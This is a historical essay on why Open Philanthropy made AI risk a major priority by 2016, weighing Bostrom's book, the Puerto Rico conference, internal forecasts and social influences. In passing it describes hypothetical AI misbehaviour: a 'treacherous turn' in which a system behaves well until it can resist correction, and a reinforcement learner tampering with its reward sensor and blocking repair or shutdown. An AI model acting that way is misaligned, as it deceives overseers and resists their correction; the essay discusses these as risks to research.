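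According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the committee that planned the conference included Russell, Hassabis and the research directors Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Much of the programme covered jobs, law and how soon researchers might build human-level AI. Bostrom spoke on the Sunday afternoon in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", alongside Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman. Yudkowsky and Shane Legg of DeepMind sat on the panel that followed.

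Tallinn, FLI and CSER supported the meeting, so the people invited were not a random sample of AI researchers. That makes it harder to infer how many researchers were worried, but it matters less for Karnofsky's question. If there had been a decisive and widely known objection to Bostrom, some of the field's leaders would probably have raised it at a session on that topic.

An open letter followed on 11 January, with more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among its first signatories, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and does not mention superintelligence or extinction. Its strongest line is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", so even someone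 who thought Bostrom's fears absurd could sign it. The signatories came to include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in machine learning.

Daniel Dewey, then at FHI, co-wrote the first draft of the accompanying list of research priorities with Russell and Max Tegmark, a physicist and one of FLI's leaders. The list put near-term matters such as AI's effect on the economy first. It recommended some work on superintelligence but also quoted an earlier panel of AI scientists that had found "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion".

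GiveWell's staff were unsure how many signatories were worried about losing control of advanced AI, but argued that it hardly mattered. If the signatories were worried, that was a reason to take the concern more seriously. If they were not, the fact that they had signed without any public disclaimer suggested that they were not engaging with the question, which was also a reason for concern. The second half of the argument is weak because people often sign broad statements without commenting on every item in a supporting document.

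Open Philanthropy gave its first public verdict in its March 2015 update on global catastrophic risks, where it called the conference "a major update". It took the open letter as fairly clear evidence that a wide range of experts saw real risks and thought useful preparatory research could begin. *Superintelligence* appears in the update only as an example of the arguments on which staff had wanted to hear mainstream experts' views.

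AI had risen in the rankings but was not yet the main priority. The organization most wanted to hire someone for biosecurity, and put AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Staff considered AI highly important and the only risk on their list that might be more threatening than biosecurity. But few people worked in the field, and Musk had just promised $10 million for research in it, so staff did not know what would be left for another funder to do.

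The two accounts differ in emphasis. In 2015 Open Philanthropy credited the conference, while in 2016 Karnofsky credited the book's reception above all and wrote that the conference had solidified the change. His shorter public summary, published on the organization's blog the same month, lists the book's reception, the conference and his growing acquaintance with AI researchers without ranking them. The accounts are compatible if the book changed Karnofsky's own mind and the conference gave the organization something it could cite. The later account is useful because it covers his private reasoning, and the earlier one because it was written within weeks of the events.

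Karnofsky recalled that by early 2015 he believed the value alignment problem was a real risk and that he had misread the experts' silence. He still did not know whether AI was a good cause for Open Philanthropy. The surge of interest that had convinced him might also have convinced other donors, in which case the field was no longer neglected.

### The critics

Karnofsky's conclusion depended on his judgment that the book's critics had raised no compelling objections. GiveWell based the same judgment largely on the Edge debate, which it considered broadly representative of the case against worrying. Its staff had also approached senior computer scientists.

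The Edge debate began with the essay *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that fear of AI belongs to a quasi-religious mythology that distracts people from real harms. One of his examples was translation software, which depends on work that companies take from millions of human translators without payment. He also imagined cheap drones that kill people at random. He thought it would make little difference whether terrorists or an algorithm controlled them, because the damage comes from the drones, and that society should therefore concentrate on controlling the drones.

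Even if Lanier's complaint about translators is entirely right, it doesn't bear on superintelligence. His point about drones does, and it works well for a weapon that people can identify and restrict. But the system Bostrom imagined could gain power in new ways, by persuading people or breaking into computers, and nobody can restrict in advance every method that something cleverer than them might use. Lanier replied, in effect, that no existing algorithm could do such things, which was true in 2014, but Bostrom had not claimed that one could.

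GiveWell agreed with Russell that many critics argued against the wrong scenario, such as a conscious machine that comes to hate people, and ignored the possibility of a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal. This was a fair answer to those critics, but the Edge debate was a poor place to look for the best objections. Brockman had asked for comments of up to 500 words on Lanier's essay, not for reviews of Bostrom's book. Of the 18 contributors, only Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had made their careers in AI research. None of the 18 raised the tool–agent distinction, but this is weak evidence about what AI researchers thought.

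Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu and one of the most prominent researchers in machine learning, was a more relevant critic. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that overpopulation there might one day be a problem, but that nobody could do useful work on it before people had even landed.

With this comparison, Ng disputes only the timing, not Bostrom's reasoning about goals. That is still a serious objection for a funder deciding whether to pay for work today, and GiveWell conceded much of it. Its staff thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and that people closer to the time might do the important work, making early efforts redundant. But they answered that a mature research field takes years to build, and that the danger might come sooner than expected.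 In a survey that Bostrom had helped to run, many researchers gave a 10% chance that within ten years machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. GiveWell had not vetted those estimates, but a 10% chance within a decade is hard to reconcile with a comparison to overpopulation on Mars, and AI has since advanced far faster than that comparison suggested.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, criticized the classic arguments for AI risk in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism careers organization. He thought they relied too much on a sudden jump in capability. If AI improves gradually, he argued, people will see weaker systems misbehave and learn from them. He also doubted that engineers would create a very capable system and only then discover its goals. In practice they improve abilities and goals together, because a household robot that damages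 the house while cleaning it is not useful. And even if most possible goals would make a superintelligence dangerous, engineers do not choose goals at random, so this is weak evidence about the systems they will build.

Russell had made a similar point to Quanta Magazine in 2015. He said a robot that cooked the family cat because the fridge was empty would ruin its manufacturer, so companies have a strong incentive to get values right. He then asked whether values good enough for a household robot would still be good enough as systems became more intelligent, and said he did not know.

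Bostrom's book contains one reply, which he called the treacherous turn. A system that is still weak might behave well because it understands that people would otherwise correct it, and might stop once it is strong enough to resist. If this is possible, good behaviour in early systems doesn't prove that their goals are safe, and gradual progress gives less protection than Garfinkel hoped. But it requires a system that can plan such a deception before anyone catches a clumsier attempt. A defender could also make a weaker claim, that the risk was plausible and the stakes enormous, which GiveWell's staff considered enough to justify preparing for it. GiveWell never endorsed all of Bostrom's arguments, and its staff pointed out that chess programs had taken decades to get from the level of strong human players to beating everyone, which is not a fast takeoff. Garfinkel still supported work on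 AI risk.

He also observed that few people had scrutinized the classic arguments in detail. This supports Karnofsky's revised view that the experts had been silent because they weren't interested. But it also means that the weakness of the criticism in 2014 was poor evidence for Bostrom's argument, because the people best placed to find its faults had barely begun to examine it.

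## The view that the decision rested on the funder's own investigation

By early 2015 Karnofsky accepted that AI posed a real risk, but Open Philanthropy still ranked it below biosecurity. In May 2016 he announced that AI risk would be a major priority. According to the second account of the decision, *Superintelligence* and its reception made the risk credible, but Open Philanthropy made it a priority because of its own work over the next sixteen months.

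The best evidence for this account comes from the two blog posts in which Karnofsky explained the decision. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years at 10% or more. He added that if he had not believed this, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority. In *The Philanthropic Opportunity*, he wrote that he had long thought the cause important and neglected, and that his biggest reservation had been about its tractability. So what changed by 2016 was that he had a view of how soon AI might matter and believed people could already do something useful about it. In the main text of the posts, he mentioned Bostrom's book only to quote a definition and to give an example of existing work on strategy.

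### Musk's money and the 2015 grant round

In March 2015 Open Philanthropy was looking for a "big bet" among global catastrophic risks, meaning a grant of at least $5 million or a full-time hire. Musk's $10 million gift to FLI had left it unsure whether the AI field needed another funder. It also thought the field was too small to keep a specialist busy, and decided to watch where Musk's money went.

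FLI invited research proposals for about $6 million of the gift. According to GiveWell, FLI received about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. Because many of these might have been poor, Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Amodei, by then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy. They concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its staff attended the review panel in late June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest. Fortune (2015) reported the outcome on 1 July as $7 million in grants to 37 research groups.

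Part of the shortfall came from Musk's terms, which required FLI to spend $2 million in each of three years. Projects lasting one or two years used up money from the early years and none from the last, so FLI could not spend the full $6 million if it funded any of them. Open Philanthropy paid for some of these short projects and persuaded many other applicants to spread their work over a longer period. It thought the extra proposals would almost certainly have failed in this round without its grant, although some might have found money elsewhere.

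The round only partly resolved the worry about Musk. Capable researchers wanted more money than he was offering, but Open Philanthropy found far fewer very strong proposals than FLI's poll of its reviewers had suggested. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because FLI had encouraged small budgets. The winners included rather little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI. The field seemed to be short of suitable researchers as well as money.

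The grant also took up a lot of staff time. Karnofsky (2015), in *Open Philanthropy Project Update*, judged that his team could have recommended it after less work and made more progress in its search for a biosecurity specialist. But he raised the priority of AI in the same update. Interest in the field was growing so quickly that it might now need a full-time specialist, and a contractor, Daniel Dewey, had begun a deeper survey of what a funder could do there. Dewey had worked on FLI's grant round, and Open Philanthropy then hired him to run its AI programme.

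This reasoning fits poorly with the criterion of neglectedness, since a growing field should need a new funder less. A defender could reply that growth also produces more people and projects worth funding. That is plausible for a field that starts from almost nothing, but the same argument could justify entering nearly any field at any stage.

### What "transformative AI" means

Karnofsky's first post in May 2016 introduced the term "transformative AI", which he defined by its effects. Roughly, it is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that left so much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition. AI counts as transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

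- AI systems can do everything that human scientists would need to do, without human help, to develop another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or earned more than half of the world's wages, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

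Neither definition strictly implies the other, but Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

"Transformative AI" is a broader term than Bostrom's "superintelligence", which has to surpass people in nearly every area. A superintelligence would probably meet the condition about jobs. But a system that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments could be transformative without being superintelligent, because it might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did while being useless at most other things.

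The broader term made the forecast easier to satisfy, because researchers would not have to reproduce every ability of the human brain. It also weakened Karnofsky's objection from 2012. A system that only proposes experiments is a tool in the sense he used then, and it has no goals that might lead it to seize power. But a dictator or a terrorist group could use it to develop weapons. He called such dangers misuse risks, and gave them the same prominence as accident risks, in which a system pursues a goal that its makers specified badly.

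Open Philanthropy's case went beyond Bostrom's on this point. In 2015 Amodei suggested that AI's effects on military strategy and the balance of power between nations might be among its most serious and least studied dangers. GiveWell noted at the time that neither MIRI nor FHI had made such scenarios a major focus.

### A 10% chance within 20 years

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and called this view moderately robust. He meant that he was fairly, but not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also produce a figure of 10% or more, and highly confident that it would produce a figure of 1% or more.

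He relied mainly on a long series of conversations with three technical advisors: Amodei, Steinhardt and another machine-learning researcher, Chris Olah. All three were close friends of his and fairly early in their careers, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. But he thought they were at the cutting edge of their field, and they were willing to spend months on a speculative question that would do little for their careers.

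They were trying to judge whether AI would need many specialized insights or only a few general ones. An artificial scientist is probably far off if reading papers, choosing a question and designing an experiment each require a fundamentally different algorithm, but it may be much closer if one method can learn all three. Karnofsky thought the state of neuroscience and AI was compatible with either possibility, but that recent progress had provided more evidence for general methods.

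His evidence was progress in deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data. In a well-known image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010, before researchers adopted deep learning for the task, to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. The same general approach had improved speech recognition and enabled programs to learn many Atari games without special tuning for each. In March 2016 it helped the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four of five games.

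The advisors also listed "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not managed to reproduce. Open Philanthropy brought them together with three other early-career researchers, and the six refined the list. It did not seem especially long, many of the problems looked as if they might share solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the participants' estimates implied a chance of at least 10%. Karnofsky thought that one to three further breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough.

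Outsiders could not check most of this. Karnofsky let the participants decide whether to publish their list, and admitted that readers could reach his view of it only by becoming experts or finding experts they trusted as much as he trusted his. He also acknowledged that the six might have overlooked many problems, in which case a short list would be weak evidence of how much work remained.

Surveys of AI researchers played a smaller part. Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI and become a research analyst at GiveWell, reviewed them for Open Philanthropy. He found only one group of respondents who were mostly AI scientists, had not been drawn from enthusiasts for human-level AI, and had been selected by an objective standard. This was the "TOP100" group, the 100 most cited living authors in AI, from the survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and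 Bostrom asked them in 2013 when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and 29 replied.

| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

The means are later because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but no year in the past. Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of the calculation. On either measure, the date for a 10% chance fell within Karnofsky's 20 years. High-level machine intelligence is also mostly a narrower concept than transformative AI, so transformative AI should be at least as likely by the same date.

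The survey has weaknesses. Only 29 of the 100 researchers replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Karnofsky suspected that most of them answered off the cuff and that some ignored the recent surge of investment. Muehlhauser noticed that the typical published forecast had been getting later by about one year every year, which suggests that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say "in a few decades". His own 70% confidence interval for high-level machine intelligence ran from 10 to 120 years. Karnofsky therefore used the survey mainly as a check. He wrote that he would have thought about the question quite differently if the experts had given a much later date for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence.

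AI researchers' forecasts had been badly wrong before. Muehlhauser concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts after that treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Karnofsky conceded that Open Philanthropy might well have believed the early optimists if it had existed then. But he thought one period of exaggeration was not enough to dismiss every later forecast.

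He also had to explain how this differed from Pascal's mugging, the argument from tiny probabilities that he had rejected in 2012. He answered that he could distinguish a 10% chance from a lower one. For example, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, though someone who had not looked into it might find that as plausible as transformative AI. His inquiries could also have lowered the figure for AI, if the list of open problems had been longer or the advisors more pessimistic about progress. This is a good answer for the 10%, because a one-in-ten chance can be taken seriously without astronomical stakes. It does not address how likely transformative AI was to end in disaster, or whether a grantmaker could prevent it.

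### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

In the second post, Karnofsky applied Open Philanthropy's usual three criteria. On importance, he compared AI with the organization's work on American policy, where the most ambitious reforms might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If AI mattered only if it became transformative within 20 years, and the chance of that was 10%, its stakes would have to be ten times as high to match a cause that was certain to be relevant, or a hundred times as high at the lower limit of 1%. Karnofsky believed that the stakes more than made up for a 10% chance, because the best and worst outcomes of a new industrial revolution were so far apart.

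That discount is the first of several. Suppose that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that it has a 5% chance of killing everyone if it arrives, and that a programme of grants would prevent one in a hundred such disasters. The programme then has a one-in-20,000 chance of saving humanity. About 7.4 billion people were alive in 2016, so this amounts to 370,000 lives in expectation. If the chance of arrival is 1% instead, the result is 37,000.

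The sum is large even without counting the future generations of "Astronomical Waste", but it depends as much on the two invented figures as on the one Karnofsky investigated. He thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, since people would take precautions, and he reported that opinions about the size of the risk differed very widely. The 20-year forecast made AI risk urgent but was not enough on its own to make it a good cause.

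Musk's gift had raised the question of whether AI risk was still neglected, and Karnofsky now thought it was. Musk was concentrating his time and much of his funding on OpenAI, then a new non-profit research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale who was working on the risks. A few organizations worked on them, including MIRI and FHI, but very few of their staff had experience in mainstream machine learning. Hardly any institution was studying how governments should respond to transformative AI. Karnofsky granted that the big AI laboratories might eventually do all this work themselves.

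Tractability had been the hardest criterion to meet. Karnofsky had argued since at least 2011 that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would probably be irrelevant. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, soon enough that the methods of the time might still be in use, and his advisors had shown him problems that researchers could study in existing systems.

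One of these concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a numerical reward. DeepMind's Atari player, for example, treated the game score as its reward. A more capable system, operating in the real world, might discover that it could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, then preventing anyone from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. This would be a correct solution to the problem its designers had set, and the behavior might not appear until the system had left the laboratory. Researchers could start looking for designs that avoid it before such a system exists. In June 2016 Karnofsky added a link to a new paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which his three advisors had written with other researchers.

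He also argued that even if the early research proved useless, funding it would create a community of people who understood both AI and its risks. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, developed this idea into Open Philanthropy's main strategy. He said that nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term course of civilization, but a funder can at least measure whether a field is growing. This partly met Karnofsky's earlier demand for plans that provide feedback. But the number of researchers in a field is a poor measure of how much they have improved safety, and Dewey acknowledged that growing the field might not be the right strategy.

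### What other AI researchers thought

In the months before the second post, Open Philanthropy approached AI and machine-learning researchers it had no strong relationship with, and made a particular effort to find critics. It requested 35 conversations and held 25. About three quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest with students and junior researchers.

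Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time thinking about the risks, and those who had views generally supported Open Philanthropy's aims. This is better evidence against his 2012 inference from the experts' silence than anything in the public debate about *Superintelligence*, because his team asked the experts directly.

The sample doesn't support a much stronger conclusion than that. The conversations were confidential and often short, so outsiders can't examine the objections. Open Philanthropy met "a couple" of highly sceptical researchers, while a few prominent ones who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. If all ten missing conversations would have been with strong sceptics, such sceptics would have made up about a third of the 35. Some researchers may also have been polite to a funder with a lot of money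 and an interest in their field. Support from people who had barely considered the subject is also weak evidence, just as their earlier silence was.

Open Philanthropy held the conversations to get reactions to plans it had already formed. Karnofsky wrote that they made his team slightly more positive. The conversations count as a test that the decision passed, whereas the three advisors had helped to shape the decision.

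### Why the bet was in staff time

For 2016, Open Philanthropy planned to commit staff time to AI but did not expect to give much money to it. According to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, it hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but set no such target for AI. Dewey would work on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who had until then worked across many causes, would both give it significant time.

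Senior staff time was scarcer than money, so committing it was the larger sacrifice. Few AI grants were ready to make, and finding or creating more would take long conversations with researchers. Karnofsky normally preferred causes where he could spend money with little effort. He expected this exception to slow the organization's choice of other causes, including its plans for scientific research, and to delay its work on comparing the cost-effectiveness of grants. He promised to review the arrangement in about a year. When Dewey reported on progress in 2017, senior staff were still spending a lot of time on AI. No other large funder had entered the field, and AI researchers had been easier to interest than expected.

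In the second post, Karnofsky acknowledged that his forecast was highly debatable and that it might be futile to plan for a technology nobody yet understood. Catastrophic accidents might also prove easy to prevent, which would make early work look like a waste. He was afraid of doing harm too, because publicity about the risks had already led to exaggerated press coverage, which could bring on premature regulation and turn AI researchers against anyone who raised the subject. He thought regulation in 2016 would probably be unhelpful because existing systems did much good and posed few risks. He still defended the decision as a risk worth taking, in keeping with hits-based giving.

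### The forecast in December 2026

The forecast runs until May 2036, so slightly more than half of its period has passed. By Karnofsky's detailed definition, transformative AI does not yet seem to have arrived. AI systems cannot do most of the world's jobs without human help, since so many involve physical work such as farming, building and caring for people. The alternative condition, which concerns wages, is closer to being met because office work pays better, but it also requires AI to work unaided. No technology centred on AI has yet driven a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

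AI may meet the condition about science first. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) tracks a related milestone, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It forecasts this for 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. It cites an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Automated AI research would not strictly meet Karnofsky's condition, which requires AI to develop some other technology, but it would probably help AI meet it sooner. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts think even superintelligence could arrive next year.

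A system could meet the definition well before its effects appear in the world economy. In a later note on the term, Open Philanthropy said it did not necessarily expect the full impact within its forecast period. The condition about science also depends on which technology people eventually credit for the transition, so they may recognize only in retrospect that AI has met it.

So far, 10% looks too low rather than too high. Karnofsky later cited an expert survey on his blog, Cold Takes, that implied about a 20% chance by 2036. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts and professional forecasters had both underestimated it. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, a 10% forecast will have been more accurate than a 1% forecast but less accurate than a 50% forecast.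 But Karnofsky gave 10% as a minimum, and he only needed to show that the chance was too large to ignore.

Karnofsky's reasoning about general methods has held up too. The main drivers of recent progress that Todd lists all build on deep learning. One is pretraining, in which a model learns from huge quantities of mostly unlabelled data. In 2016 Karnofsky had said that learning without labels, called unsupervised learning, might prove hard enough to slow the whole field dramatically.

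## How much of the decision can be credited to FHI

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed that AI posed a real risk, and by May 2016 he believed that it deserved to be a major priority. The reception of *Superintelligence* mainly affected the first conclusion and Open Philanthropy's own inquiries mainly affected the second, so both accounts can be largely true. Neither rules out a third account, that Karnofsky came to agree with the people he lived and worked among. Some of those people came from FHI, so this account could add to the institute's credit, but it weakens the claim that evidence drove the decision.

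### The people around Karnofsky

The closest link was Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) reports that an extract from Beckstead's doctoral work on existential risk won an FHI essay contest. Beckstead titled the finished dissertation *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. In his retrospective for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that Beckstead had much stronger connections to other effective altruists than he did, and that he had encountered some of their views through Beckstead.

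Dewey also came from FHI, so two of the three people Open Philanthropy assigned to AI in 2016 had worked there. In *The Philanthropic Opportunity*, Karnofsky presented such connections as an advantage. He thought a funder could easily do harm in this field, and that the best protection was to know the people who had thought about it most. His example was Dewey, who had worked at FHI and FLI and been a research associate at MIRI. Dewey also compiled the list of recent advances in AI that Karnofsky used to support his 20-year forecast.

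Other influences had less to do with FHI. Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar were among the people who told Karnofsky about AI risk in 2007 and pointed him to "Astronomical Waste". By 2016 Karnofsky was particularly impressed with Shulman, who he thought had broad knowledge and read as critically as GiveWell would. Karnofsky had met his three technical advisors, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, through GiveWell and effective altruism. Many of his employees belonged to the movement too.

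The best support for this account is Karnofsky's own description of his reasoning. As he came to think better of effective altruists, he became more inclined to believe that they had thought through their arguments, including the one about AI. But one of the main reasons he thought better of them was that he had come to see their focus on AI as "genuine early insight" rather than a "strange obsession", so each belief supported the other. Being proven right about AI would have been a good reason to trust them more, but in 2016 nobody yet knew whether they were right. More people had begun to take them seriously, which is weaker evidence.

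Agreement among friends can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is a serious risk, and then four friends say that it is, each of whom is twice as likely to say so if it is true than if it is false. If the friends reached their views separately, the odds rise from 1:4 to 16:4, a probability of 80%. If all four are repeating what they heard from one source, their agreement counts only once, and the probability rises to about 33%.

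Karnofsky's advisors fall between these cases. They worked in machine learning and drew on their own knowledge of it, but he knew them through a movement in which many people already worried about AI.

### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky expected readers to suspect that his social circle had influenced him, and he called it a real but "relatively minor" factor. He wrote that his housemates, apart from Beckstead, tended to sympathize with effective altruism without being closely involved in it, and that he had little social contact with others in the community, although he met many of them through work.

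This seems to conflict with his statement four months earlier that his main advisors were close friends. His definition of "effective altruism community" may explain the difference. In the retrospective, he used the term only for people he had not first met as donors to GiveWell or as promoters of its work, so his estimate of the community's influence may exclude friends he had met through GiveWell. The estimate also leaves out most of the contact that mattered, since he and his colleagues discussed AI at work.

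The history of his views was a better reply. He had known members of this community since 2007, enjoyed their company and writing, and attended the 2011 Singularity Summit, MIRI's annual conference, but he still rejected their case in 2012. He even distrusted his liking for them, because he suspected that he and they both overrated arguments made in a certain style, and he tried to learn from conventionally successful people instead. So friendship with believers was not enough to persuade him. Amodei, one of the friends who later advised him, had also doubted MIRI's approach in 2011.

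But his contact with the community grew while his views were changing. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and visited Britain in 2014 and 2015, which gave him more chances to meet effective altruists. In San Francisco he also met more people who worked on AI, so the dates fit both explanations. His agreement with effective altruists may also have led to some of the contact. In Open Philanthropy's essay on hits-based giving, he wrote that his interest in effective altruism had led him to some of these friendships.

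Karnofsky treated the risk of an echo chamber separately from his social life. When he announced the priority in May 2016, he listed among his reservations the possibility that his closest advisors and other effective altruists were reinforcing his view of AI's importance. He said this remained a concern but not a fatal one. He had answered it more fully a month earlier in the essay on hits-based giving, where he defended taking advice from friends. Besides the safeguards of disclosing ties and looking for critics, he wanted key staff to understand the main issues themselves, where practical, so that they would not have to rely on friends' judgment. He also wanted them to keep asking how their relationships might be distorting their view.

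The argument is stronger for single grants than for the choice of a cause. A funder who makes a bad grant on a friend's recommendation usually loses the money and can compare the result with other grants. But if friends persuade him that a field matters more than it does, he may judge every later grant in it by the same mistaken standard. Open Philanthropy's best protection against this was its 25 conversations with AI researchers outside its circle, though they came late.

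### What outside critics have said

Benjamin Hoffman made a related charge in *Effective altruism is self-recommending* (2017). He compared the movement to a three-year-old who earns stickers for good behaviour, then covers the whole chart with stickers herself and expects praise. He argued that GiveWell measured its success by visits to its website and money donated on its advice, and had not checked whether its predictions about saving lives came true. He said it then used the trust it had earned to move into fields where results were even harder to check. He called such arrangements "closed validation loops".

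Hoffman was responding to Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, where a housemate of Karnofsky's was a leading researcher, but he said nepotism was not his main objection. He agreed with Open Philanthropy about the risks of AI, and he knew and liked Beckstead. His criticism therefore suggests that outsiders had no good way to tell whether the 2016 decision was right, not that it was wrong.

Hoffman's criticism does apply to part of Karnofsky's reasoning. Karnofsky counted the attention that effective altruists had brought to AI risk as one of their accomplishments, and attention is the kind of measure Hoffman distrusted. But some of that attention came from people such as Russell, who knew the technology and were independent of the movement, so their interest is a better check than website visits.

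Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, followed effective altruism's online forums for four years without taking part and analysed 4,836 texts. She argues that the movement presented itself to the public as a campaign against poverty, while its core members had cared about AI and existential risk from the beginning. Toby Ord was a researcher at FHI in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, one of the movement's founding organizations, and Bostrom helped create its first logo. That year, Shulman posted an agenda on a utilitarian forum, and Gleiberman considers this agenda virtually identical to the movement's later priorities.

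If she is right, some of what Karnofsky learned from effective altruists came originally from Bostrom's circle, and FHI deserves some credit for it. But her account fits Ord and Beckstead much better than it fits Karnofsky. He co-founded GiveWell, the other organization she traces the movement to, and in 2012 he publicly argued at length, on its members' own forum, against giving money to MIRI. Her evidence shows that the idea was circulating around him for years, but not why he accepted it when he did.

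### The candidate causes compared

The table lists the main candidates in roughly the order they began to matter. The last column is a judgment about what would probably have happened if FHI had never existed.

| Candidate cause | Date | What it changed, by Karnofsky's account | Would it have happened without FHI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's arguments | From 2007 | Introduced him to the value alignment problem, though he rejected MIRI's case at first | Yes |
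| Progress in deep learning | About 2012 to 2016 | Made agents look easier to build than tools, and helped to support the 20-year forecast | Yes |
| Talks with friends and researchers in AI | 2013 to mid-2014 | Weakened his belief that experts had strong hidden objections | Probably |
| *Superintelligence* | July 2014 | Little by itself, since he found its message close to MIRI's | Probably not |
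| The book's reception | From mid-2014 | Produced his "most dramatic update" on the hidden objections | Not in this form, though Russell was already worried |
| The Puerto Rico conference | January 2015 | Confirmed that his earlier view was wrong | Probably, with a different programme |
| The technical advisors | 2015 to 2016 | Supplied most of the basis for the forecast, and problems to work on | Yes |
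| Former FHI staff | By 2016 | Brought him into contact with others' views, and surveyed the field | No, though others might have done the work |

The book can explain only part of the decision, because Karnofsky was already leaning towards making AI a priority in a note of June 2014, a month before publication. A conversation with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, which MIRI published in January 2014, had also helped to persuade him that his opponents were not relying on tiny probabilities. He gave some credit to his private reading in history as well, in which FHI had no part. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had reasoned from simple premises to conclusions that his contemporaries found repugnant, and many of those conclusions now looked prescient. This made Karnofsky less suspicious of simple arguments for strange conclusions.

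FHI also had little to do with the progress in AI that weakened his objection about tools. He had thought it unlikely that agents would be easier to build than tools, or that people would be unable to inspect a system's reasoning. The success of reinforcement learning made both possibilities look more plausible, and deep learning did the same for the second.

This progress also makes it harder to say why the book was received as it was. Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million, and one prominent researcher estimated that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the 1950s. *Superintelligence* reached researchers when their field was suddenly attracting money and attention, and it might have had a much quieter reception in 2009.

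If Bostrom had not written it, Open Philanthropy would probably have continued its investigation, since Karnofsky already hoped to make AI a priority. It might also have followed Berger's suggestion and paid credible researchers to assess the risk in public. That would have prompted some of the same reactions, but later and from fewer people. The conference would probably still have taken place in some form, because FLI ran it and had other supporters. However, Bostrom spoke there, and Dewey helped draft the research priorities that followed. Without the survey that Bostrom ran with Müller, the forecast would have depended even more on Karnofsky's friends.

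Ough reports that both Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised the book, but in 2016 Karnofsky knew of no large private funder besides Musk who was focused on the risks of AI. So a very rich philanthropist could admire the book without making AI risk one of his main causes. Unlike most of the book's wealthy readers, Open Philanthropy had investigated the field and knew the people who worked in it. These cases are too few to prove much, but they are evidence against crediting the decision mainly to the book.

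### Ideas, respectability and people

FHI's claim to have originated the idea is weak. Karnofsky learned of the value alignment problem from MIRI's supporters, and Bostrom published both "Existential Risks" and "Astronomical Waste" before the institute opened in 2005. It contributed by giving Bostrom the conditions in which to develop the argument. Its staff did not have to teach, and according to Ough, Bostrom tried to shield them from the other distractions of academic life.

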